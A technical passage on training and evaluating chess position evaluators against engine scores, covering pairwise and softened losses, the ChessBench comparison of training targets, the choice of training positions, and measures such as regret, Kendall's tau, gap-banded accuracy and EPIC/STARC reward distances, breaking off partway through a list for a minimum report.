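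### The Bradley-Terry loss

Researchers who train on pairs today usually use a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each option a positive strength and assumes that the odds of a beating b equal the ratio of their strengths. If the strength of a move is exp(r), where r is the network's score for it, then

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

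Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(a)) gives

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Training makes the recorded rankings as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the sum of −log P over all pairs. If g is the score gap in favour of the preferred move, each pair contributes

loss(g) = −log sigmoid(g) = log(1 + exp(−g))

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every move in a position doesn't change it. The added constant can be different for each position, so a score of 5 in one position and 3 in another doesn't show that the first is better. This doesn't matter if the network only has to choose among moves in one position, but it matters in a search, which has to compare positions at the ends of different lines. Training on the ends of search lines, as Tseng and colleagues did, teaches the network to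 compare some of these positions. DeepChess trains on pairs from different games, which teaches comparisons across a wider range of positions.

### Why the gaps have no natural size

The loss on a correctly ordered pair is 0.313 at a gap of 1, 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. It keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero. If a network orders every pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair without changing which moves it picks, so no finite gap is best. The size of the gaps after training depends on when the researcher stops and on any penalty for large weights.

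Hoki and Kaneko saw this happen in shogi (*Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, 2014). They fitted the values of the 13 piece types with a later version of Tesauro's method, whose loss also approaches zero as the gap grows. After about 100 iterations, all the values kept rising while their ratios stayed the same. The expert's move scored at least as high as the alternative in 94 percent of pairs. If it had done so in every pair, the values would have grown without limit.

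Hoki and Kaneko's own method fixes the sum of the 13 piece values at 6,500 and penalises large values for the other weights. With a new update rule as well, the piece values settled within 40 iterations. The loss is also different:

loss(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.0273 × g))

This loss is close to a count of wrongly ordered pairs. A pair adds about 0.06 to the loss if the expert's move scores 100 points higher than the other move, about 0.94 if it scores 100 points lower, and never more than 1. The Bradley-Terry loss grows roughly in proportion to the size of a mistake, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect. That is a reason to prefer the bounded loss for records of human games, where the move labelled best is sometimes a blunder.

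Fixing the overall scale does not make individual gaps match the reference. Suppose two networks rank a over b over c and score a 6 points above c. The first has gaps of 3 and 3. The second keeps the proportions of the reference, in which a leads b by 2 points and b leads c by 25, so its gaps are 0.44 and 5.56. The total Bradley-Terry loss over the three pairs is 0.10 for the first network and 0.50 for the second. Training on the plain ranking therefore favours the first network, even though its gaps are out of proportion to the reference.

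### Softening the labels

The solution is to replace "a is better" with a probability q that depends on the reference gap. The loss for a pair becomes

−q log sigmoid(g) − (1 − q) log(1 − sigmoid(g))

Its derivative with respect to g is sigmoid(g) − q, so the loss is lowest when sigmoid(g) = q. If D is the reference gap and T is a constant chosen by the researcher, setting q = sigmoid(D/T) makes the best score gap exactly D/T. With T at 10 percentage points, the three pairs have these targets:

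| Pair | Reference gap | Plain label | Softened label | Best score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| b over c | 25 | 1 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| a over c | 27 | 1 | 0.94 | 2.7 |

The gaps add up (0.2 + 2.5 = 2.7), so one set of scores can fit all three pairs. The gaps still determine each position's scores only up to an added constant.

The choice of unit for D can matter a great deal. In the Penrose position, the toy engine prefers bxa4 to Kf3 by 400 centipawns, which is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. With T at 100 centipawns, the softened label for this preference is 0.98. With T at 10 percentage points, it is 0.50, so training on the pair pushes the network to rate the two moves as equal.

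T also controls how much weight large gaps receive. Near the minimum of the loss, its curvature is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a and b but only 0.06 for a and c. A small error in the gap between a and c therefore adds about a quarter as much to the loss as the same error in the gap between a and b. Raising T makes the weighting more even.

Another option is to measure q by labelling some positions twice, as in the noise test described earlier. If a longer search keeps the order of 80 percent of pairs with a given reference gap, q for those pairs is 0.8. The network's gaps then reflect how reliable the engine's order is, which need not be proportional to how serious a mistake is.

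### Best moves

Training on best moves is also called behavioural cloning. The network gives each legal move a score y and converts the scores to probabilities:

P(m) = exp(y(m)) / Σ exp(y(k)), summed over all legal moves k

The loss is −log P(m*), where m* is the labelled move. With only two legal moves, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. Like Bradley-Terry, it doesn't fully determine the scores, because adding a constant to all the scores in a position leaves the loss unchanged, and raising the labelled move's score always lowers it.

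The loss also doesn't depend on how the network ranks the other moves. If the label in the Penrose position is Kf3, a network that gives Kf3 a probability of 70 percent has the same loss whether it spreads the remaining 30 percent over the three other king moves, which also draw, or puts it all on bxa4, which loses.

Human records partly make up for this. Different experts choose different moves in the same position, so a network trained on their games learns how popular each move is. An engine at a fixed setting normally gives one answer, so the training target is 100 percent for that move, even if another is only a fraction of a point behind. These targets can be softened too. If each move's target probability is proportional to exp(win percentage / 10), the targets for a, b and c are 53, 43 and 4 percent.

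### Scores

Training on scores is the most direct method. The usual regression loss is the squared difference between the network's score and the label. It is lowest when the network predicts the average label for positions it cannot tell apart. Adding a constant to these predictions or rescaling them would therefore increase the loss.

David, Koppel and Netanyahu (2011), in *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions*, fitted a small evaluation function to Falcon's scores, measuring error as the average absolute difference. The function had fewer than 40 parameters, while Falcon's had more than 100. They started with 1,000 random sets of parameters, then repeatedly recombined the most accurate ones and made random changes. Over 300 rounds, which took about seven minutes, the best set's average error on the training positions fell from over 130 centipawns to 28.

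Even a small error can swap the ranking of two close moves. Suppose a network's errors on a, b and c are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. It would rank b above a about 32 percent of the time, but would almost never rank c above either. Errors for moves in the same position are probably correlated, since the resulting positions are similar. An error that affects all the moves equally doesn't change the ranking, although regression still penalises it.

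### ChessBench

The largest published comparison of the three targets is by Ruoss and colleagues, who named their dataset ChessBench. They took positions from 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023 and removed duplicates. Stockfish then scored every legal move in each position, which would have taken a single processor 8,864 days. This produced 15.3 billion action-values, each the score of one move in one position. The test set came from 1,000 games played the following month, but 14.7 percent of its positions, mostly from early in the game, also appear in the training data.

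The networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models, with up to 270 million parameters. The input is a 77-character text description of the board, followed by the move. The largest network trained for 10 million steps of 4,096 examples each, or 2.67 passes through the data. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest score.

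Ruoss and colleagues treated score prediction as classification. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 points wide, and trained the network to predict a probability for each bin. The network's score for a move is the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities, so it can fall between two bin values.

Plain classification treats the neighbouring bin as just as wrong as one at the other end of the scale. The HL-Gauss loss avoids this by spreading each label over several bins. It centres a normal curve with standard deviation σ on the exact score y. The target probability for a bin that runs from l to u is the area under the curve between those points:

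q = Φ((u − y)/σ) − Φ((l − y)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the targets are rescaled to add up to 1. The training loss is −Σ q log P, summed over the bins, where P is the network's probability for each one. With σ at 0.75 of a bin's width, a score in the middle of a bin gives that bin about 50 percent, each neighbour 23 percent and the next bin on either side 2 percent. (Ruoss and colleagues also give σ as about 0.05 of the whole scale. That would fit about 16 bins, so anyone who wants to reproduce the loss with 128 should check the code.)

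They tested these choices on a smaller network with 9 million parameters, trained on a million games. The network picked Stockfish's top move in 61.8 percent of test positions with HL-Gauss, 61.9 percent with plain classification and 58.9 percent with squared error. The test set has over 60,000 positions, so the advantage of both classification methods over squared error is much larger than the sampling error. The smoothing in HL-Gauss made no difference to this measure. The network solved 82.0 percent of puzzles with smoothing and 80.6 percent without it, but with 1,000 puzzles that difference could easily be chance. Using more than 32 bins made little difference.

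### The three targets compared

Ruoss and colleagues also used the same small network to compare targets. Besides action-values and best moves, they trained it on state-values, which score a position as a whole. A program that uses state-values tries each legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest score. The Elo ratings below are relative to the network trained on best moves, which is set at 0 in each column.

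| Target | Stockfish's top move | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-values | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State-values | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best moves | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Action-values appeared to be the best target in Ruoss and colleagues' first comparison, mostly because there were more of them to train on. A million games provide 1.6 billion action-values, but only about 55 million state-values and the same number of best moves. When Ruoss and colleagues retrained all three networks on 40 million labels each, action-values lost their advantage over state-values, except that they still gave a better ranking of all the moves.

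The network trained on best moves remained about 250 points behind, or an expected score of about 19 percent against either of the others. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this is because a best-move label discards all the engine's information about the other moves. They expect that training on a full distribution over moves, like the 53, 43 and 4 percent above, would largely close the gap, but they did not test this.

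The engine time needed to produce the labels also matters. Each state-value or action-value label took one search, so the equal-data test also gave those two networks roughly equal engine time. Each best-move label took about 29 searches, though one ordinary search would find a best move with much less engine time.

### How well the largest network plays

Playing without search, the network with 270 million parameters was rated 2299 ± 15 in the researchers' own tournament. The Stockfish setting that labelled its training data was rated 2711, and the 412-point difference gives the network an expected score of about 8.5 percent against it. Size helped, since the version with 9 million parameters was rated 2025. Leela's value network, which learned from self-play and also played without search, was rated 2418.

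The largest network earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues mention that the two groups' ratings may be on different scales, and that people tend to resign lost games while programs play on. Strong players who reviewed the games also found that most losses to programs came from one tactical blunder in the game, of a kind few human opponents could exploit. Average error over millions of moves is a poor guide to how often such blunders occur.

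The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. All forced mates have the same label, and several winning moves can fall into the top bin, so it sometimes switched between winning plans and made no progress. A longer game makes it more likely that a mistake will turn the win into a draw or a loss. For the network's games on Lichess, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish confirmed that the position was won. They also corrected the score of any move that would cause a draw by repetition, because the network's input is only the current position, without the earlier moves.

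### Choosing the training positions

Ruoss and colleagues kept one copy of each position in their training set, although early positions recur constantly in real games. When they drew positions as often as they occur in real games, the share of top moves matched fell from 63.0 to 48.2 percent, and the share of puzzles solved from 83.3 to 49.9 percent. Part of the first drop may come from the test set, which also contained each position only once. The puzzle results don't depend on that test set, so the loss of variety in training evidently made the model worse.

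The right training positions depend on where the network will be used. The network inside Stockfish evaluates positions at the ends of search lines. It is fast because a move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program updates the first layer's sums instead of recalculating them. An engine normally searches through any pending captures before evaluating a position. This is called quiescence search, and a position with no pending captures is called quiet. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the search plays out the exchange first, so the network doesn't evaluate the position in the middle of it.

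Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, turned this into a filter for a Chinese chess engine. They collected positions from 44,000 master games and 30,000 games between engines, and tried every legal move from each. They kept a resulting position only if it passed three tests:

- The king is not in check.
- The evaluation without search is within 60 centipawns of the result of a quiescence search.
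- The evaluation without search is within 70 centipawns of the result of a normal search.

They also recommend that at least half of the scores lie between −100 and 100 centipawns and at least 40 percent lie outside that range. They warn that an engine whose network was trained only on level positions will give away two rooks and still score the game as equal.

Tan and Watkinson Medina's network won 65 percent of games against the hand-written evaluation that had labelled its data, a gain of about 100 Elo. They say that unfiltered positions ruin training, but they give no results for a network trained without the filter, so the size of the filter's effect is unknown. The filter also discards positions where search substantially changes the old evaluation, which are the positions where the new network would have most to learn.

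A filter of this kind would be a mistake for a network that has to choose moves or give rewards without search, because the network itself must detect that a rook is about to be lost. ChessBench includes these cases, since it scores every legal move, and most legal moves are bad.

Rare positions are also a problem when the labels are human moves. Hoki added 50,000 amateur games from the internet to Bonanza's data, partly to cover positions where a king has entered enemy territory. According to Igami, this weakened the program, and Hoki dropped the games. The games added unusual positions, but also amateur moves as labels. When an engine provides the labels, researchers can use the positions and ignore the moves, as Ruoss and colleagues did with their Lichess games.

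### Positions from the same game

The choice of training positions can cause overfitting. The best-known example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its value network predicted the winner from a position. When DeepMind trained it on successive positions from the same games, the network memorised the results of those games and did much worse on new ones. Successive positions differ by a single stone and every position in a game has the same label, so the 200 positions in a 200-move game give the network only one result to learn from.

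To solve this, DeepMind generated new games by self-play and took only one position from each. Igami writes that this produced 30 million positions.

Engine scores reduce the problem because each position has its own label, and the score can change sharply after a blunder. But neighbouring positions still look alike and often have similar scores, so the training and test data should come from different games. Otherwise a model can do well on the test by memorisation, as may have happened with DeepChess.

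### Engine-trained networks in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Mészáros and colleagues trained their own network on ChessBench's labels, and Hwang and colleagues used the 270-million-parameter network as a reward model. However, self-play data has produced networks that play better without search. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Monroe and Chalmers's transformers, which learned from self-play games, outperform theirs at a similar size and need less computation. Some of that advantage comes from an architecture designed for chess.

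Models trained to imitate engine scores are most successful when used inside a search. The strongest example in chess is Stockfish 19's evaluator, which learned from scores produced by Leela, a network trained largely through self-play. The Leela-scored training set has at least ten times as many labels as ChessBench.

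## Measuring agreement between model scores and reference gaps

After training a network on any target, a researcher needs to measure how closely its scores match the reference. The common measures test different things, so which of two models looks better can depend on the measure. The position below has five legal moves, and all the scores are invented win percentages.

| Move | Reference | Model A | Model B |
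|---|---|---|---|
| a | 62 | 58 | 62 |
| b | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| c | 59 | 57 | 59 |
| d | 41 | 49 | 12 |
| e | 12 | 30 | 41 |

Model A puts b ahead of a and squeezes the scores together, so the worst move looks only moderately bad. Model B matches the reference exactly on the three good moves but swaps the scores of d and e, which are 29 points apart. The usual measures give these results:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
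|---|---|---|
| Same top move as the reference | no | yes |
| Regret | 2 points | 0 points |
| Pairwise accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean absolute error | 6.6 points | 11.6 points |
| Slope of score gaps on reference gaps | 0.59 | 0.53 |

### The chosen move

Top-1 agreement is the share of test positions in which the model and the reference have the same top move. Model A's choice of b, which loses 2 points, counts as the same failure as choosing e, which would lose 50. Model B passes because the measure compares only top moves. Where the reference has several moves tied for best, a fair test counts any of them as a match.

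Gomboc, Buro and Marsland object in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance* that many positions have no clearly best move. They also cite the Deep Thought team, who later built Deep Blue. The team fitted their program's evaluation to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games and found that matching the grandmaster's choice more often was "not really the same thing" as playing better.

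Top-K agreement is more lenient. It counts a success when the model's top move is among the reference's best K moves, so model A passes when K is 2. A researcher can also check the reverse, whether the reference's best move is among the model's top K. That version suits a network that only suggests moves for a search to examine. It also fits Marsland's earlier finding, reported by Gomboc and colleagues, that tuning a program to rank recommended moves fairly high was effective, but trying to rank them above every alternative was counterproductive.

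A random choice among n legal moves succeeds with probability K/n, so top-3 agreement is guaranteed in an ending with three legal moves. Top-K agreement also doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. In a puzzle with a single winning move, the second-best move may turn a win into a draw or a loss, but it still counts as a success when K is at least 2.

Regret measures that cost directly:

regret = R(reference's best move) − R(model's top move)

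Here R is the reference's score. Regret is zero for every move tied for best, so it needs no special rule for ties. It should also track playing strength, since *London Calling* (2018), a blog post about a statistical model of chess players, reports that engine values for the moves people choose correlate very closely with their Elo ratings.

Average regret can hide rare blunders. A model that gives up 1 point on every move has the same average as one that plays perfectly except on every fiftieth move, where it loses 50 points, but the second is far more likely to lose a level game. Reporting how often regret exceeds some threshold, as well as the average, therefore helps.

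Noise in the labels also inflates regret. The reference's best move is the one with the highest of many noisy scores, so its score is more likely to be too high than too low, and even a perfect evaluator would have some measured regret. Rescoring both that move and the model's choice with a longer search removes much of this bias.

### The order of the moves

Pairwise accuracy is the share of all pairs of moves that the model puts in the same order as the reference. Kendall's tau expresses the same count on a scale from −1 to 1. If C pairs are in the same order and D in the opposite order, then for n moves

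tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Without ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + tau)/2. Five moves make ten pairs, and each model in the example gets nine right, so both have a tau of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Model A's wrong pair is 2 points apart and model B's is 29 points apart, but neither measure depends on the size of the gap.

Gomboc and colleagues argue that an evaluation function only needs to put positions in the right order. Minimax search only compares positions, so it would choose the same moves if the scale were stretched in any way that preserved their order. They therefore tuned the weights of eleven features in a chess program to maximise tau, and the tuned program played about as well as one with hand-tuned weights. The argument doesn't apply to a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's, which averages the values of many lines. Scores of 90 and 10 have the same average as two scores of 50,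 but stretching the scale can make those averages differ, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. The sizes also matter for a reward model when training averages rewards over many answers.

Tau can also be high when the model chooses a bad move. Suppose a model ranks 30 legal moves perfectly except that it puts the 22nd-best move first. That move is now in the wrong order with the 21 better ones, so 21 of the 435 pairs are wrong and tau is 0.90. According to *spearmans and kendalls* (2025), researchers who compare rankings often consider them "effectively equivalent" at 0.9 or above, which would be a dangerous rule for a model that has to choose a move.

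One remedy is to give more weight to mistakes near the top. The usual weighted version, called AP correlation, takes each move from second place down in the model's ranking and finds what fraction of the moves ranked above it belong above it. It averages these fractions and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. Model A gets 0.5 because its mistake is in first place, and model B gets 0.875. The Python code *ranking stability* implements a variant that Urbano and Marrero proposed in 2017 to handle ties. The weighting depends only on rank, so a 2-point mistake in first place still counts for more than a 29-point mistake in last.

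### Tied scores

In the Penrose position, the four king moves draw and the three pawn moves lose. With these exact values as the reference, 9 of the 21 pairs are ties, six among the king moves and three among the pawn moves. Suppose a model gives all seven moves different scores and puts every king move above every pawn move. It orders all 12 untied pairs correctly, but the formula above gives a tau of only 12/21, or 0.57, because the ties still count in the denominator.

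A version called tau-b corrects for ties. If T of the N pairs are tied in the reference and U are tied in the model's scores,

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T)(N − U))

The model's tau-b is now 12/√(12 × 21), or 0.76. This is still below 1 because tau-b reaches 1 only if the model ties the same moves as the reference. If we leave out the pairs tied in the reference, the model's pairwise accuracy is 100 percent, which is the fairest description of this model.

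All three calculations have similar names, so papers need to state which one they used. For example, TensorFlow's *kendalls tau* computes tau-b, while *spearmans and kendalls* uses the plain formula. If the reference gives every move in a position the same score, tau-b divides zero by zero. In a test set with many decided games, the choice between dropping such positions and counting them as zero can noticeably change the average.

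### The size of the scores

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's score and the reference's:

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |r(m) − R(m)|, summed over the n moves

where r(m) is the model's score for move m. Model A's errors are 4, 1, 2, 8 and 18 points, which average 6.6. This measure is the only one in the table that changes if a model scores a whole position too high. Adding 10 points to all of model A's scores raises its error to 14.2, although its choice and every gap stay the same. Such a shift matters only when the evaluator is used inside a search.

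The correlation between model and engine scores over a large set of positions has a similar weakness, since most of it can come from telling won games from lost ones. Pebblebed's *Introducing Nous* describes a network whose scores for chess positions had a correlation of about 0.86 with a strong engine's. Play got worse whenever the developers let the network rank the candidate moves and pick the best, and much better when it could only veto obvious disasters. The post is weak evidence because it is on an investor's blog, but simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points between positions but only 5 between moves within a position. A network whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 15 points would then have a correlation of 0.86 overall, but only about 0.32 among the moves of a single position.

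To test the gaps themselves, a researcher can fit a line through the origin to all pairs of moves. If D is the reference gap for a pair and g is the score gap,

slope = Σ gD / Σ D²

A slope of 1 means the score gaps match the reference gaps on average, and a slope of 0.5 means the score gaps are about half as large. The line should pass through the origin because swapping the two moves in a pair reverses the sign of both gaps. Model A's slope is 5270/8994, or 0.59, and model B's is 4789/8994, or 0.53.

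The two slopes are similar for different reasons. Model A shrinks nearly all the gaps, and its gaps correlate with the reference's at 0.99. Model B enlarges some gaps, shrinks others and reverses one, and its correlation is 0.53. The slope is therefore hard to interpret without the correlation. If a network is trained with a ranking loss, its gaps have no natural size, and the slope only shows how to convert the network's units into win percentage.

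Noise in the reference lowers the slope too. If a tenth of the variance in the reference gaps is random error, a model that output the true values would have a slope of 0.9. Regressing the gaps from a much longer search on the original reference gaps gives a realistic target slope for the model.

### Why ChessBench's tau is only 0.259

In Ruoss and colleagues' comparison of training targets, the 9-million-parameter action-value network picked Stockfish's top move in 63.0 percent of test positions, but its average tau was only 0.259. Without ties, that tau corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 63 percent. The two percentages measure different things and match by coincidence. Random guessing would order half of all pairs correctly but would pick the top move out of 30 legal moves only about 3 percent of the time.

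The figures are consistent because tau in chess mostly measures the order of moves that no good player would consider. With 30 legal moves, only 29 of the 435 pairs include the best move. A model that always found the best move and ordered the rest at random would have a top-1 agreement of 100 percent but an average tau of only 0.07.

Two other networks in the same paper rank in opposite orders on the two measures. The one trained on best moves matched 56.7 percent of Stockfish's choices and had a tau of 0.116. A convolutional network trained on action-values matched only 37.6 percent but had a higher tau, 0.171. The first network solved 65.7 percent of puzzles and the convolutional one 17.3 percent, so the network with the higher tau was the weaker player.

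Near-ties are one likely reason the action-value network orders so few of the other pairs correctly. If the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3 points, it orders 55 percent of pairs correctly when the reference gap is half a point, 59 percent at 1 point, 88 percent at 5 points and 99 percent at 10 points. A pairwise accuracy of 63 percent would fit a typical gap of about 1.4 points. The error size is assumed and the explanation is inferred, because Ruoss and colleagues do not report accuracy by gap.

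Their experiment with coarser labels gives this some support. Tau was 0.260 with 256 bins for the win percentage, each 0.4 points wide, and 0.248 with 16 bins, each over 6 points wide. The network evidently gained little from finer labels, as one would expect if it couldn't order close moves. But the smoothing in the loss may preserve some information about where a score lies within its bin, so the coarse labels may have hidden less than their width suggests.

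Ruoss and colleagues gave all forced mates the same label, and the resulting ties must also lower tau. They do not say which version of tau they used, though Google DeepMind's public code, *searchless_chess*, includes the evaluator. Ties alone are unlikely to explain a tau of 0.259. If the network ordered 90 percent of the untied pairs correctly, about two thirds of all pairs would have to be tied to lower tau that far under the plain formula, and about nine tenths under tau-b. Some decided positions may have nearly that many ties, but most ordinary positions probably don't.

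Bad moves probably matter more. The dataset's win percentages are skewed towards zero, where a difference of two pawns, such as −800 against −1000 centipawns, is worth only 2.5 points. In a hypothetical position with 30 moves, if 20 are bad and the network orders those at random, tau can't exceed 0.56 on average, even if every other pair is right. With 25 bad moves, the limit is 0.31. The skew is reported, but the network's poor ordering of bad moves is an inference.

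The order among bad moves could also be noise in the labels. Ruoss and colleagues did not clear Stockfish's memory between the moves of a position, and they say this made its evaluations of the first moves less accurate. However, longer searches do not seem to help. Tau was 0.256 for a network they trained and tested on labels from 0.05-second searches, and 0.259 for one they trained and tested on labels from 0.5-second searches. Two runs with apparently identical settings differed by the same amount. Noise that a tenfold longer search removes is therefore probably not the main cause, unless the longer search also produced distinctions that were harder to learn.

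The low tau is most plausibly due mainly to near-ties, including those among bad moves, and partly to exact ties. This could be tested directly by recomputing tau three times on the public dataset: without tied pairs, without pairs less than 2 points apart, and without pairs in which both moves are more than 20 points worse than the best. If tau rose sharply only in the third case, for example, the bad moves would be mainly responsible.

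### Analysis by gap size

A more general solution is to sort all pairs into bands by the size of their reference gap and report each band separately. The researcher fixes the bands before scoring the model. For each band, the report gives the share of pairs in the right order and the mean score gap, counted as positive when the model agrees with the reference and negative when it does not. The ten pairs from the example fall into three bands:

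| Reference gap | Pairs | Mean reference gap | A: accuracy | A: mean score gap | B: accuracy | B: mean score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 3 | 2.0 | 67% | 0.7 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 15 to 25 points | 3 | 19.3 | 100% | 9.7 | 100% | 48.3 |
| Over 25 points | 4 | 43.5 | 100% | 26.3 | 75% | 7.3 |

The table shows a difference between the two models that tau did not. Model A's only mistake is between two moves that are nearly equal, and its gaps in the other bands are about half to two thirds of the right size. Model B makes no mistakes on close pairs but gets one of the largest gaps wrong.

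In a real test set, a position with 40 legal moves has 780 pairs of moves and one with 10 has 45, so a plain average over pairs mostly describes middlegames with many legal moves. Giving each position in a band the same total weight avoids this. The table should also show, for each band, how many pairs the reference puts in the opposite order when it searches for longer.

Two papers from 2026 designed their tests to exclude doubtful comparisons. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write short programs that each check a position for one feature, or motif, such as a lead in material. They scored each motif by how well it separates good from bad among positions the model has not seen. To test whether higher-scoring motifs contain more chess knowledge, they used sets of ten motifs as the inputs to simple linear evaluators, each fitted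 to Stockfish's scores on 200,000 positions.

The test paired two continuations from the same starting position, one beginning with Stockfish's best move and the other with a weaker move. The evaluator agreed with Stockfish if it scored the better continuation higher. The test used 100 starting positions with eight pairs each. The correlation between a set's average motif score and its agreement with Stockfish was 0.66.

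Press and Golubev kept a starting position only if the best move scored between +75 and +125 centipawns and the alternative scored at least 75 lower. They applied a similar filter to the positions at the end of each continuation, after rescoring them at depth 18, and also required these positions to be quiet. Their Go positions had a minimum gap of 7.5 points on the board, as judged by the engine KataGo, but they ran the paired test only in chess.

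The gaps between the final positions run from about 7 to 27 percentage points by the Lichess formula, so Stockfish's preference is unlikely to be noise. Because the test covers only this range, it can't show how an evaluator handles near-ties, which would need a band of smaller gaps, or moves that lose at once. An evaluator could also do well on the test and still fail in the middle of an exchange.

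In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether chess commentary by language models recognises bad moves. Stockfish labelled each move by how much win percentage it gave up: at most 10 points was good, 10 to 20 an inaccuracy, 20 to 30 a mistake and over 30 a blunder. They dropped the 60 of 325 positions where the move was an inaccuracy, because human annotators often disagree with the engine there for sound practical reasons, so including them would have tested agreement with a cutoff.

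That left 224 good moves and 41 bad ones, so commentary that never criticised a move would be right 84.5 percent of the time. Hebbar and colleagues therefore report F1 for bad moves, which combines the share of criticised moves that are bad with the share of bad moves that are criticised, and is zero for commentary that never criticises. Qwen3-32B had the highest F1 among models without access to chess tools, at 40.9 out of 100. It criticised 91 moves, including 27 of the 41 bad ones, for an accuracy of only 71 percent.

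Pairwise accuracy has the same problem when one kind of pair dominates. If 90 percent of the pairs compare a sensible move with an obvious blunder, a model that only counts material will do well. Reporting accuracy by band fixes this without discarding any pairs. An ambiguous band can stay in the table with its own row, showing the model's accuracy and how often the reference is inconsistent. Dropping that band would hide the point at which accuracy begins to fall.

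Some benchmarks set the gap size deliberately. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) asks language models to pick Stockfish's score for a position from five options, which are 200 centipawns apart or, for a harder test, 100. Its tactical questions come from puzzles, so that a model doesn't have to choose between moves of similar quality. The larger gaps between moves in puzzles may also be why Ruoss and colleagues' network did better on them than at matching Stockfish's choices in ordinary positions, even though a puzzle can require several correct moves. Accuracy figures from tests with different gap sizes are not comparable.

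Pairs can also be sorted by the model's score gap to show whether large gaps deserve more trust than small ones. In a similar analysis, Press and Golubev asked 15 titled players to choose between two explanations of the same position. On questions where at least 75 percent of the players agreed, they preferred the explanation with the higher automatic score in 63.7 percent of responses when the scores differed by at least 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. This rose to 73.2 percent for differences of at least 0.5 and 76.9 percent for at least 0.75. Each of these groups includes the next, so separate bands would show the trend more clearly. This analysis is especially useful for a reward model because training most strongly reinforces the answers with the largest score advantage.

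### Distances that ignore shifts and rescaling

Two reward functions can assign different rewards and still make the same play best. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change which play is best, and neither does potential shaping, which gives each position s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Over a whole game, the added terms cancel except at the start and the end, so if Φ is zero at the end, shaping changes the total reward from a given position by the same amount however the game is played.

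In 2020, Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions that ignores these changes. It first removes any shaping from a reward R by computing

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the move, and the average E is over positions S and S′ and moves A drawn at random from chosen distributions. The distance depends on the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves:

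distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant and a positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

The calculation is much simpler when the task is to choose one good move, as in a puzzle. With γ at 0, the first step subtracts the average score of the moves in the position from each score. In a game, the average should cover only the legal moves. For the five moves in the example, the EPIC distance from the reference is 0.07 for model A and 0.48 for model B. Model A is much closer because shrinking all the gaps evenly doesn't change the distance, while reversing a large gap increases it a lot.

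STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a family of such distances. Each one removes the shaping, divides each reward by its overall size and measures how far apart the results are. One way to remove the shaping is to choose a fixed player and calculate how much better each move is than that player's average. In the one-move case, with a player who chooses at random, this is the same subtraction as before, and the straight-line distance between the results is exactly twice the EPIC distance. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a change in play is an improvement by one reward, its loss by the other is at most a constant times the distance, which limits the damage from training on the wrong reward.

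These distances suit a learned evaluator that serves as a reward, since only the preferred play matters. They are formally defined for a single decision-maker, so in a two-player game the opponent has to be fixed. They are less suited to an evaluator used inside a search, since the one-move version of EPIC ignores offsets that vary from position to position. Ignoring the scale can also be a mistake when training adds the reward to another term, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because doubling the reward halves the relative weight of the penalty.

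Both distances are sensitive to a nonlinear change of unit, such as from centipawns to win percentage. Three moves at 0, 300 and 1000 centipawns have win percentages of 50, 75.1 and 97.5. The order is identical, but the EPIC distance between the two sets of scores is 0.13, nearly twice model A's distance from the reference. The model's scores and the reference scores should therefore both be in win percentage before they are compared.

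The result also depends heavily on the sample. If the researcher compares only the engine's top three moves, a, b and c, model A's distance rises to 0.69 and model B's falls to 0. Which model looks better therefore depends on whether the sample includes the two bad moves. Large differences also dominate a correlation, so a few positions with blunders can outweigh many close decisions. The guarantee for STARC applies to a distance over every possible move in every position, which nobody can compute for chess. A model can have a distance of zero on a sample of master games and still make large errors in positions that masters never reach.

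### A minimum report

A useful report on a learned evaluator would include:

- the reference's version, search limit and treatment of mates and ties, with the number of games, positions and moves in the test;
- top-1 agreement, with any tied best move accepted, next to the reference's agreement with its own longer search;
- average regret in win percentage, and the share of positions where it exceeds 10, 20 and 30 points;
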